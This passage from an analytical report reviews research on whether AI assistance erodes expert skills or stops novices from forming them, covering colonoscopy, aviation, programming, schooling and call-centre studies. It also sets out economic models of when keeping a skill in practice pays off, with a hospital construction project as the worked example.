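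Margondai and colleagues also find it hard to reconcile genuine skill loss with the fact that the other outcomes did not fall significantly. This objection seems weaker. The number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, but it varied too much between patients for a study of this size to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a change of almost half in their rate, in either direction.

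In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. The term is fair because the study had no comparison group.

It is also unclear how much this kind of AI helps. Zhou reports that across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. But Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues found no benefit at Stanford, where the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% before it (*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, 2023). They did not assign patients at random, but they compared the results with five units that had no AI. The randomised trial in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* found almost no difference either (38.4% with AI and 37.7% without).

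Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in them might have done worse than usual whenever the AI was off. In their own data, the AI seems to add 2.9 points to detection compared with AI-free examinations in the same months, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the months before the AI arrived. Zhou thinks the suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already been using AI.

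### Did later studies find the same loss?

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

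| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to roughly 23%. They also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If the experienced doctors mostly ignored the AI, removing it would have had little effect on them.

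The study had no comparison group. The less experienced doctors' last phase came about two years after their first examination in the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest the effect may disappear once people no longer have the AI. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of ability. However, an average over the whole last phase could also hide a few bad weeks at the start.

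*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one hospital in Japan for three years while it used AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

A letter about the same study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and detected invasive cancer at more than double the rate with AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be a problem with using the AI rather than a loss of skill, but it shows why a steady detection rate can be misleading, since a doctor could find more tiny growths and fewer dangerous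 ones with no change in the total.

### Pilots and the mental picture

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots handle routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and graded their performance.

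*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. According to Margondai and colleagues, the skills of working out what has failed and deciding what to do next also suffered.

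With all the automation off, the crew had to keep track of where they were and where they should be going. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work". The researchers suggest that how well pilots retain these skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is on.

The experiment included a small number of pilots, with no record of how well they had performed before they used automation. Some may never have been good at the tasks they found hard, so the results do not prove that their skills declined.

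The distinction still matters for project managers. For the hospital's project director, chairing a meeting or updating a schedule might be like manual flying, while knowing who is waiting for whom is like tracking the aircraft. If the coordination software fails on the day the ventilation units arrive damaged, the director has to know that the ceilings cannot close until the ducts are in, that the inspector is coming on Thursday, and when the surgical staff have to leave their old ward. A director who has read only the AI's summaries for a year might run the emergency meeting smoothly but not know whom to call first.

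If project work resembles flying in this respect, colleagues may not notice the loss, because they see the director chair meetings every week but seldom see him or her work out a plan without help.

### How does disuse affect different skills?

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People showed almost no skill loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without using a skill, their performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

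Performance declined less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and less on tasks that depend on speed than on those that depend on accuracy. This matches the pilots' results. Checking an AI's schedule is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so the skill it requires is more likely to fade.

The size of the loss is a poor guide to how much skill an experienced director would lose. The people studied had stopped using a skill altogether, often soon after learning it, while a director who works with AI still uses parts of the skill every week. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of skills that involve movement, also notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps in practice. In *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, the average loss was only 0.38 standard deviations, though it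 was again greater for tasks that required more thinking.

One example from office work is closer to project management. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. When it was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Lower effort does not easily explain forgetting how to do a task, although it could explain a careless mistake.

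### What radiotherapy staff reported

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied the first year of an AI that drafts radiotherapy plans, which determine how much radiation reaches a tumour and the organs around it. The 42 participants were 15 doctors, 12 physicists, seven planning specialists and eight administrators from a North American hospital system with five sites. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people described their thinking as they worked.

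In a study by Ehsan and colleagues, clinicians' planning became 15% faster with AI. But after a few months, one experienced specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another participant accepted the AI's suggestions without knowing the reasons for them. The researchers concluded that the clinicians' manual skills had atrophied.

Interviews and workshops can show that experts feel a change, how their habits have shifted, and what problems don't appear in speed and quality figures. They can also suggest which skills to test. But they cannot show how much worse the same people would now be at planning without AI. Someone who approves plans too quickly may still be able to make a good one from scratch. People can also lose skill without noticing, or feel less confident even though their skill hasn't declined.

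Partway through the year, after staff raised concerns, the researchers added a display showing who had made each earlier decision and why. Later remarks may therefore reflect the discussion of those concerns as well as the AI itself.

### Do explanation, negotiation and advice decay too?

None of these studies tested whether people get worse at explaining, negotiating or advising after an AI has done it for them. Some writers still extend the colonoscopy result to other professions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites it to warn that psychologists could lose diagnostic skill, and describes the result as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy. The colonoscopy study measured how often doctors found a growth, not how accurate their diagnoses were, and a psychologist's diagnosis is a very different task from watching a screen.

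The pilot study and the reviews of skill decay suggest that the ability to work out an explanation would fade sooner than the ability to deliver it. A director who presents AI-written reasons to the board still practises speaking clearly and staying calm, but gets no practice at working out the reasons and may struggle when a board member questions them.

How well people retain their negotiating skills depends largely on how often they negotiate. Most people bargain over small things all the time, at work and at home, but a project director may handle a large contract change only a few times a year. The director learns to recognise the contractor's bluffs partly through the minor disputes in between. If an AI agent settles all of those disputes, the director will have had much less practice before the next large negotiation.

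An adviser may become less useful without losing any skill. A director who stops visiting the site no longer knows that the team is exhausted, but could find out in one visit. If the director no longer thinks to ask about the team, that is closer to skill decay and probably harder to reverse.

Academics in the US, the UK and Switzerland warn of "epistemic de-skilling", a broader loss of judgement among managers (HR Dive, 2026). They argue that managers who use AI as a shortcut, especially under time pressure, may lose moral insight and practical knowledge that they would otherwise gain from experience. Managers who use it to challenge their own assumptions could become more skilled. HR Dive's report on their article mentions no sample or measurements, so this is best treated as a theory. Part of it concerns knowledge that managers would never acquire, which is a separate problem from losing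 existing skills.

Researchers could test this theory by asking experienced project directors to negotiate a contract change with an actor, explain the result to a mock board and advise a client, all without AI. They would then give a random half of the directors an AI for such work and repeat the exercise with everyone a year later. Assessors who did not know which directors had used AI would score the recordings. Another session a week after that would show whether any loss disappeared after a little practice.

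## Learning with AI: skills that never form

Suppose the hospital project hires an assistant who has never built a schedule without AI. In a test without AI, the assistant finds only 10 of 20 planted clashes. Nobody can say that this skill has declined, because there is no earlier score. The assistant may still be improving, or may have stopped learning.

Failing to acquire a skill is different from skill decay. Suppose two groups of new assistants each find 6 of 20 clashes on their first day. Six months later, those who worked without AI find 14 and those who worked with it find 10. The AI group has lost no skill, but it has improved half as much. Testing only that group would show its progress from 6 to 10 and miss the shortfall.

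### Why the gap is easy to miss

An expert whose skills decline may notice it, like the radiotherapy specialist who complained of rusting intuition, but a beginner has no memory of doing better. Supervisors may not notice the problem either. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary on AI and training, points out that a memo a junior analyst wrote with a lot of AI help looks the same as one the analyst wrote alone.

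*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of how people use AI mostly show them using skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. The most informative studies randomly assign some learners to use AI, then test every learner without it.

### What an AI answer replaces

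Suppose the assistant estimates that fitting the ducts above one operating theatre will take three weeks, and the job takes five. The foreman explains that the inspector has to see the ducts before anyone closes the ceiling, and only visits on Thursdays. The assistant's next estimate allows for the inspector's visits.

To make the first estimate, the assistant had to decide what the job involved. The error showed that something was missing, the foreman supplied it, and the next estimate tested whether the assistant had understood. If an AI had provided the five-week estimate at the start, the schedule would have been better, but the assistant might never have found out about the inspector.

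AI doesn't have to remove all of this. It can explain the delay as well as the foreman, and probably more patiently. But when AI answers first, the assistant no longer attempts an answer or makes the error that would have shown them what to ask.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio and could search the web. A random half could also ask GPT-4o, which was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

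According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group scored 50% and the other group 67%. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010).

AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. However, all 26 of them completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Some AI users lost up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

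The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Many errors were misspelt names, and people learn very little from fixing those. But people without AI also made more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without waiting for its result, and the quiz tested those ideas. The groups' scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think people learned this skill by fixing their own errors. That seems likely, although the experiment did not vary the errors separately from access to AI.

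They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
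| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%, which is close to the score of the group without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. We therefore can't conclude that asking for explanations removes the harm. The 86% also comes from just two people.

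People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so the effort that matters seems to be thinking rather than typing.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the result is not limited to beginners. An experienced project director who moves into an unfamiliar kind of contract might face the same problem. However, the participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged some to delegate. They also took the quiz straight away. In a real job, they might have used Trio again the following week and caught up.

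Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when agents write code with less human involvement. But current models can explain code better than GPT-4o could, so better AI could either increase or reduce learning, depending on whether people ask for explanations.

### Ten minutes of help, then none

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, including this final test.

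| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who could not do fractions could still pass with the AI's answers. As a result, they excluded about a quarter of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a test taken before anyone had the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping between the two groups in that experiment was small enough to be chance.

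How people used the AI seems to matter too. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but it had only three easy problems. People who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%, which suggests that the groups also differed in motivation or ability.

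### Lost skill or less effort?

The results fit a change in effort better than a loss of skill, since adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never work alone do not find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either explanation.

Skipped fraction problems counted as wrong, but even if everyone had solved the extra ones they skipped, the gap would have shrunk by only about half. The rest came from wrong answers, which may also reflect less effort.

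Missed practice is another possible cause. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was identical to an earlier practice problem. People without AI had recently tried to solve it, and had seen the solution if they got it wrong. Many in the AI group had probably just asked for the answer. This is a real difference in learning, but it could be limited to remembering that one problem.

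Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on their answers and mistakes carried no penalty. Paying for correct answers and testing everyone again the next day would help settle the question. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude from the wider research that early studies of AI have not established a lasting decline after people stop using it.

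A brief drop in effort could still matter if it happens every day. An assistant who gives up quickly on each difficult estimate gets less practice, and after a year might lack the skill as a result. These experiments make this more plausible but don't show that it happens.

### Two chatbots in a school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI in the mathematics lessons of nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. The exam problems closely matched the practice ones, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the pupils' grades.

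One group of classes practised with only their books and notes. A second had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A third had a guided tutor that used the same model but was also given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The table uses estimates from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, converted to scores out of 100.

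| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used books. This difference was only 5.4 points out of 100 because exam scores were low.

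Copying is a more likely cause of the pupils' exam results than wrong methods learned from the chatbot. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, and its mistakes clearly lowered practice scores, but they had no clear effect on scores on the matching exam problems. A current model would rarely get such problems wrong, which would raise practice scores further without giving pupils any more reason to think.

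Pupils who used the guided tutor avoided the loss, but they did about as well on the exam as pupils with a textbook, even though the tutor had more than doubled their practice scores. The experiment cannot show whether the hints or the correct solutions protected them, because the tutor had both.

The pupils did not notice this. Those who used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor thought it had improved their exam results.

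A similar pattern appears outside experiments. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that after ChatGPT's release, students preparing for college mathematics placement tests solved more word problems in unsupervised practice but did substantially worse on the same kind of problem under supervision. This is weaker evidence than the school trial because other things may have changed over those years.

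### When people learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with 211 undergraduates in which AI improved learning. Students had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool, and the rest could not use AI. On a test straight afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

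Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, which may explain why they learned more. Those who used it mainly for explanations kept their gains on the test. Those who used it mainly to write wrote somewhat better essays with AI, but that advantage was gone a week later. Cheating was more common in the AI group and may explain some of the benefit on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that it accounts for a modest share at most.

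The call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues offers evidence from actual work. The AI that suggested replies to workers occasionally broke down for a few minutes or hours, which created an unplanned test of how well they worked without it.

One month after workers got the AI, they were not much faster during outages than they had been before they had it. After three months, they handled chats faster during outages than they had before the AI. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed many of its suggestions from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. This suggests that the workers who improved had learned from the AI, since people who merely depended on it should have slowed down when it failed.

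Outages were rare and did not happen at random, so the chats during them may have been unusual. The estimates are imprecise and measure the length of each chat, not whether the worker solved the problem. Even so, the study followed people for months in a real job, unlike the laboratory experiments.

The outages make this study more informative about learning than *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised trial at Alibaba in which AI raised customer ratings most for the agents who started with the lowest ratings. That paper leaves the question of whether those agents learned anything to later research.

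### Why do the results differ?

How people used the AI's answers probably explains much of the difference in what they learned. Many times a day, a call-centre worker had to decide whether a suggestion fitted the customer's problem, and then saw how the customer reacted. This was a kind of attempt with quick feedback. A pupil who copied an answer made no attempt and got no useful feedback until the exam.

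The help available without AI also differed, and AI has more to add where the existing teaching is poor. Call-centre workers had previously received brief weekly coaching, in which a manager might tell them to be quicker without saying how. The Turkish pupils had a teacher's review of the topic, a textbook and their notes.

Brookings proposes that support work is largely finding answers that already exist, so AI can pass on what the best workers know. This may also help explain the undergraduates' gains, since their test covered facts and concepts they could learn by reading. The explanation fits the programming trial less well, because part of that quiz was also conceptual.

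Total learning also depends on how many cases a learner sees, so AI can increase it even when the learner gets less from each case, if it adds enough cases. An assistant who could make 40 estimates a year alone might review 100 with AI, or 2.5 times as many. If the assistant learns 30% as much from each review as from making an estimate, total learning falls by a quarter (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75). If the assistant learns half as much, it rises by a quarter. In the programming trial everyone had the same two tasks, so extra cases could not make up for learning less from each.

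Time may matter too. The call-centre workers showed little benefit in outages after one month, so an hour-long experiment could miss gains of this kind, as well as harm that builds up slowly.

### How junior project staff learn

None of these experiments involved junior project staff, so applying their results to a building project is inference. The risk might lie, for example, in three ordinary parts of a junior job.

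Estimating, like the work on the ducts, lets people try, make mistakes and get fairly clear feedback. If the assistant only forwards the AI's estimates, the feedback is about the AI's work, and the assistant may learn how often the AI is wrong but not how to work out why.

People learn much of drafting from corrections. An assistant might write to the contractor about the late ventilation units, and the contracts manager might send the letter back because it does not count as formal notice under the contract. If an AI gets the letter right first time, the hospital is better protected, but the assistant may not learn what formal notice is, and the manager doesn't find out that the assistant has never heard of it.

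In a difficult meeting, the assistant might hear the contractor say that the units are "practically finished" and the director ask for a factory test certificate. When the contractor admits that no test has been done, the assistant learns what "practically finished" can mean. An AI summary of the meeting might record only that the contractor expects to deliver on time.

AI could also help with each of these. It can explain a clause at any hour, and an assistant who spends less time on minutes and formatting could go to more meetings, if the employer uses the saved time that way.

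In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior programmers, most participants said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One feared never being as good as "someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something. Questions about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design remained.

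That is partly good, because the remaining questions are about things the AI may not have been told. But a senior colleague who answers a simple question sometimes notices a bigger misunderstanding, which is less likely if nobody asks. The participants also could not know how good they would have become without AI, so their accounts do not measure how much they failed to learn.

Other programmers are more positive. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills. But people can do something with AI without learning it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled consultants without a technical background to do data science, but they lost that ability when they no longer had the AI.

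### Fewer junior jobs

People also fail to acquire skills when they can't get jobs in which to practise them. In the first of two studies Brookings describes, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16% in relative terms since generative AI became widely available. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable.

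Hosseini and Lichtinger examined data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with other firms, because the adopters sharply reduced junior hiring, not because they dismissed juniors. Their senior employment hardly changed.

Neither study could assign AI to firms at random. Firms that adopted it early may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors, such as having hired too many a few years earlier. The figures also cover many occupations, so they do not show what is happening to assistants on building projects.

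If AI is responsible for even part of the decline, it could affect the supply of future project directors more than any learning effect in the experiments. An assistant who relies on AI for estimates still visits the site, meets the foreman and sees some of the estimates go wrong, but someone the contractor never hires doesn't get that experience.

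## The economics of keeping a skill

A contractor that stops hiring assistants saves their wages at once. Keeping an experienced director practised at estimating also costs money, because an estimate takes longer without AI, and some skills are not worth that cost.

### The calculator argument

Most adults gave up long division when calculators became cheap, and few miss it. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. Hardly anyone now thinks literacy made people less capable, though Plato condemned writing for weakening memory.

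The argument works for calculators because they give the right answer if the user presses the right keys, and they are nearly always at hand. Slips are also easy to catch, since someone adding up a bill of about £50 will notice a total of £5,000. Doing the sum by hand teaches an adult very little about which numbers to add. *Brainrot* (2026) similarly describes the harm as small or absent for adults who already know arithmetic.

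People can safely let go of some project skills, such as converting units or adding up a table of costs. Construction scheduling is different because a schedule that leaves out the inspector's visit looks as tidy as one that includes it, and an assistant learns that the inspector matters partly by making the estimate. Better models may make the schedule more reliable without changing either fact.

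Caosun and Aral (2026) also point out in *The Augmentation Trap* that earlier tools did well-defined tasks, which limited how much thinking people could hand over, whereas users of AI set that limit themselves. Margondai and colleagues treat it as an open question whether generative AI will turn out as harmless as the calculator.

### What is practice worth?

One reason to stay in practice is to catch the AI's mistakes. The yearly value of practice for this purpose is roughly

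decisions per year × AI error rate × gain in error detection × cost per missed error

Suppose the hospital's project director reviews 200 AI recommendations a year and 2% of them are wrong. A director out of practice would catch 40% of the errors and one in practice would catch 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points. If each missed error costs £50,000, practice is worth 200 × 0.02 × 0.2 × £50,000 = £40,000 a year. Ten working days of practice at £600 a day would cost £6,000, far less than the benefit.

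If the AI is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the same practice is worth £4,000, which is less than it costs. Practice breaks even at an error rate of 0.3%. A second AI that checks the first also lowers the value of practice. If it caught three-quarters of the errors in the original example, and the director's gain on the rest were still 0.2, practice would be worth £10,000.

Practice also does not help if the director has no chance to use the skill. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) simulated people working with AI and found that, even with no skill loss, the person and the AI together did no better than the stronger of them alone. They did better only after the simulation was changed so that human skill could improve the joint result. This follows from how the simulation was built, but a director who sees recommendations only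 after the contractor has acted on them has similarly little chance to improve the result.

### What the formula leaves out

False corrections can cancel the benefit of practice, as they did in the earlier formula for accuracy after review. If practice makes the director more willing to overrule the AI, and they wrongly change an extra 1% of its right recommendations at £10,000 each, the loss is about £20,000 a year. That loss halves the value of practice with the weaker AI and far exceeds its value with the better one. Practice that makes the director better at recognising right answers would instead reduce false corrections and add to the benefit.

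Rare disasters can matter as much as all the ordinary errors combined. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 contains a mistake that would cost £10 million, and practice raises the chance of catching it by the same 0.2. This adds another £40,000 a year. But the hospital would see such a mistake only about once in 50 years, so its records would probably show no sign of the risk. Practice on ordinary decisions may also do little to help people recognise a mistake this rare.

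Outages make practice valuable even if the AI is never wrong. If the software is down for five days a year, and an unpractised director's decisions cost £2,000 a day more than a practised one's, practice saves £10,000 a year. A backup system from another supplier might save most of that more cheaply.

The value of a skill may also become clear only when conditions change, for example when a new fire regulation makes past projects a poor guide. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems as something people maintain by exploring and experimenting. In the model, this ability is harder to rebuild when little of it is left, because the mentors and routines have gone too. If it falls below a threshold, it keeps declining even after people stop using AI.

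This worrying possibility looks remote in Battu's own illustration. With the values chosen there, the ability recovers by itself once AI use stops, unless it has already fallen below about 5% of its maximum. The result also depends on AI replacing exploration. If AI leads people to test more ideas, the model predicts that their ability to adapt will grow.

### How more AI could lower output

The formula takes the director's skill as given. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets skill depend on how people work with AI and shows that better assistance can reduce total output.

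In one model, effort, skill and AI all contribute to a task. People work until more effort is no longer worth it, so they contribute less when AI contributes more. Effort helps people move up through skill levels, and forgetting moves them down. More AI therefore reduces effort, slows skill gains and, in the long run, leaves fewer people at the highest levels.

A small version with invented numbers shows how this affects output. Workers are either novices, whose skill contributes nothing, or experts, whose skill contributes 14 units. The first 10 units from all sources combined produce one unit of output each, and any further units produce half a unit each. Each unit of effort is a burden to the worker equal to 0.8 units of output, so workers make up any shortfall below 10 and then stop. Each year, a novice has a 2% chance of becoming an expert for every unit of effort, and an expert has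 a 20% chance of becoming a novice again.

| AI's contribution | Novice's effort | Long-run share of experts | Novice's output | Expert's output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 12 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 10 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9% | 10 | 16.5 | 10.6 |
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 12.5 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

Better AI never reduces the output of a novice or an expert. Yet when its contribution rises from 5 to 9, average output falls below the level without AI, because so few experts remain. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In the last row, the AI is good enough to make up for the loss of experts.

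Aouad and colleagues prove that output falls in part of the range under two conditions. Extra assistance must slow the growth of skill by proportionally more than it raises the additional output that skilled people produce, and skills must fade fast enough. If experts almost never lost their skills, nearly everyone would eventually become an expert despite the AI. They therefore expect the problem more with new and advanced skills than with basic ones.

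The result depends on the assumption that skill grows through effort, which AI reduces. If skill grew at a rate independent of effort, better assistance would always raise output.

Their second result doesn't depend on skill loss. Suppose a worker always succeeds at a job unaided, but the effort is as bad for them as losing 20% of the result. If the AI succeeds 75% of the time, the worker does the job unaided. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the worker is better off relying on it, but the job then fails one time in ten, so the employer gets less than with the less reliable AI. This assumes that the worker has to decide how hard to work before seeing whether the AI has failed.

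### When the manager has a shorter horizon

Workers often don't choose how much AI they use. Caosun and Aral model a manager who makes that choice by weighing extra output now against lower skill later. In their model, a worker's skill gradually settles at their full potential multiplied by the share of work they do without AI, so someone who uses AI for half of their work ends up with half of their potential skill.

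One example compares a manager who expects to stay for three years with a worker planning a ten-year career. The manager sets AI use at 26% of the maximum, and the worker's skill settles at 75% of their potential. The worker would choose 14%, and their skill would settle at 86%.

With these values, the model shows why the manager might see nothing wrong. If the worker starts at full potential, output first jumps by about 24%. It drops below its old level only after nearly five years, by which time the manager has left, and eventually settles about 6% below that level.

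Caosun and Aral call it an "augmentation trap" when AI leaves a worker worse off over a lifetime than they would have been without it. Their example is not a trap if only output counts, because the early gains slightly outweigh the later losses. It becomes one if the worker also places even a small separate value on the skill, perhaps because it would help them find another job.

Warning managers about skill loss would not solve the problem, since the manager in the model already foresees the loss. A longer horizon would help, but the result also depends on the assumption that using AI always displaces practice. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that this excludes AI that teaches. The call-centre workers who became faster even during outages may have been using AI of this kind. Caosun and Aral also assume how quickly skill fades and recovers, with half of any loss returning in about 2.3 years of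 unaided work.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

An engineer who works out why two ducts clash solves today's problem and may also leave a note that helps the next project. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models that second benefit. In the model, people learn in order to solve their own problems, and their learning adds a little to shared knowledge, though nobody pays them for it. If AI gives each person good advice about their own case, they learn less, and shared knowledge stops growing while parts of it go out of date.

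This can become a spiral, because people who know less in general also gain less from studying their own case. In the worst outcome, shared knowledge disappears, and even accurate personal advice is useless without it. That outcome can sustain itself only if learning effort is so sensitive to its rewards that a 1% fall in the benefit of learning cuts effort by more than 4%. If effort is less sensitive, better AI still reduces shared knowledge, but a community with some knowledge doesn't lose all of it.

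*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this sensitivity. It also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension of their model, in which some knowledge survives even in the worst case. The extension seems more realistic than the main model now that AI has solved open problems in physics.

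In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. On a building site, an older foreman can pass on what the records leave out, but only while there are younger people there to learn it.

The MIT Stone Center draws a drastic policy from the model, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The evidence is too thin to justify either measure. The model gives much better support to sharing what people learn, which always improves welfare within the model. For the hospital, that could mean recording why the ducts clashed as well as how the engineers moved them.

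### Why a firm may invest too little

Suppose a contractor can spend £30,000 teaching an assistant to estimate well. The skill will be worth £10,000 a year for ten years, or £100,000 in total. If the contractor expects the assistant to leave after two years, it can recover at most £20,000, so it doesn't pay for the training. The later benefits would go to the assistant and rival firms. Each contractor wants the industry to have skilled estimators but would rather hire one whom another firm has trained.

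The problem is worse because it appears late. Brookings argues that today's experts use AI well partly because they went through years of training that AI now lets others skip, so a shortage will appear only when those experts retire. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies Caosun and Aral's argument to whole cohorts of staff. In every version of its model, AI cut the wage bill whether or not the firm was still producing skilled people, so the firm could not detect the problem from its accounts.

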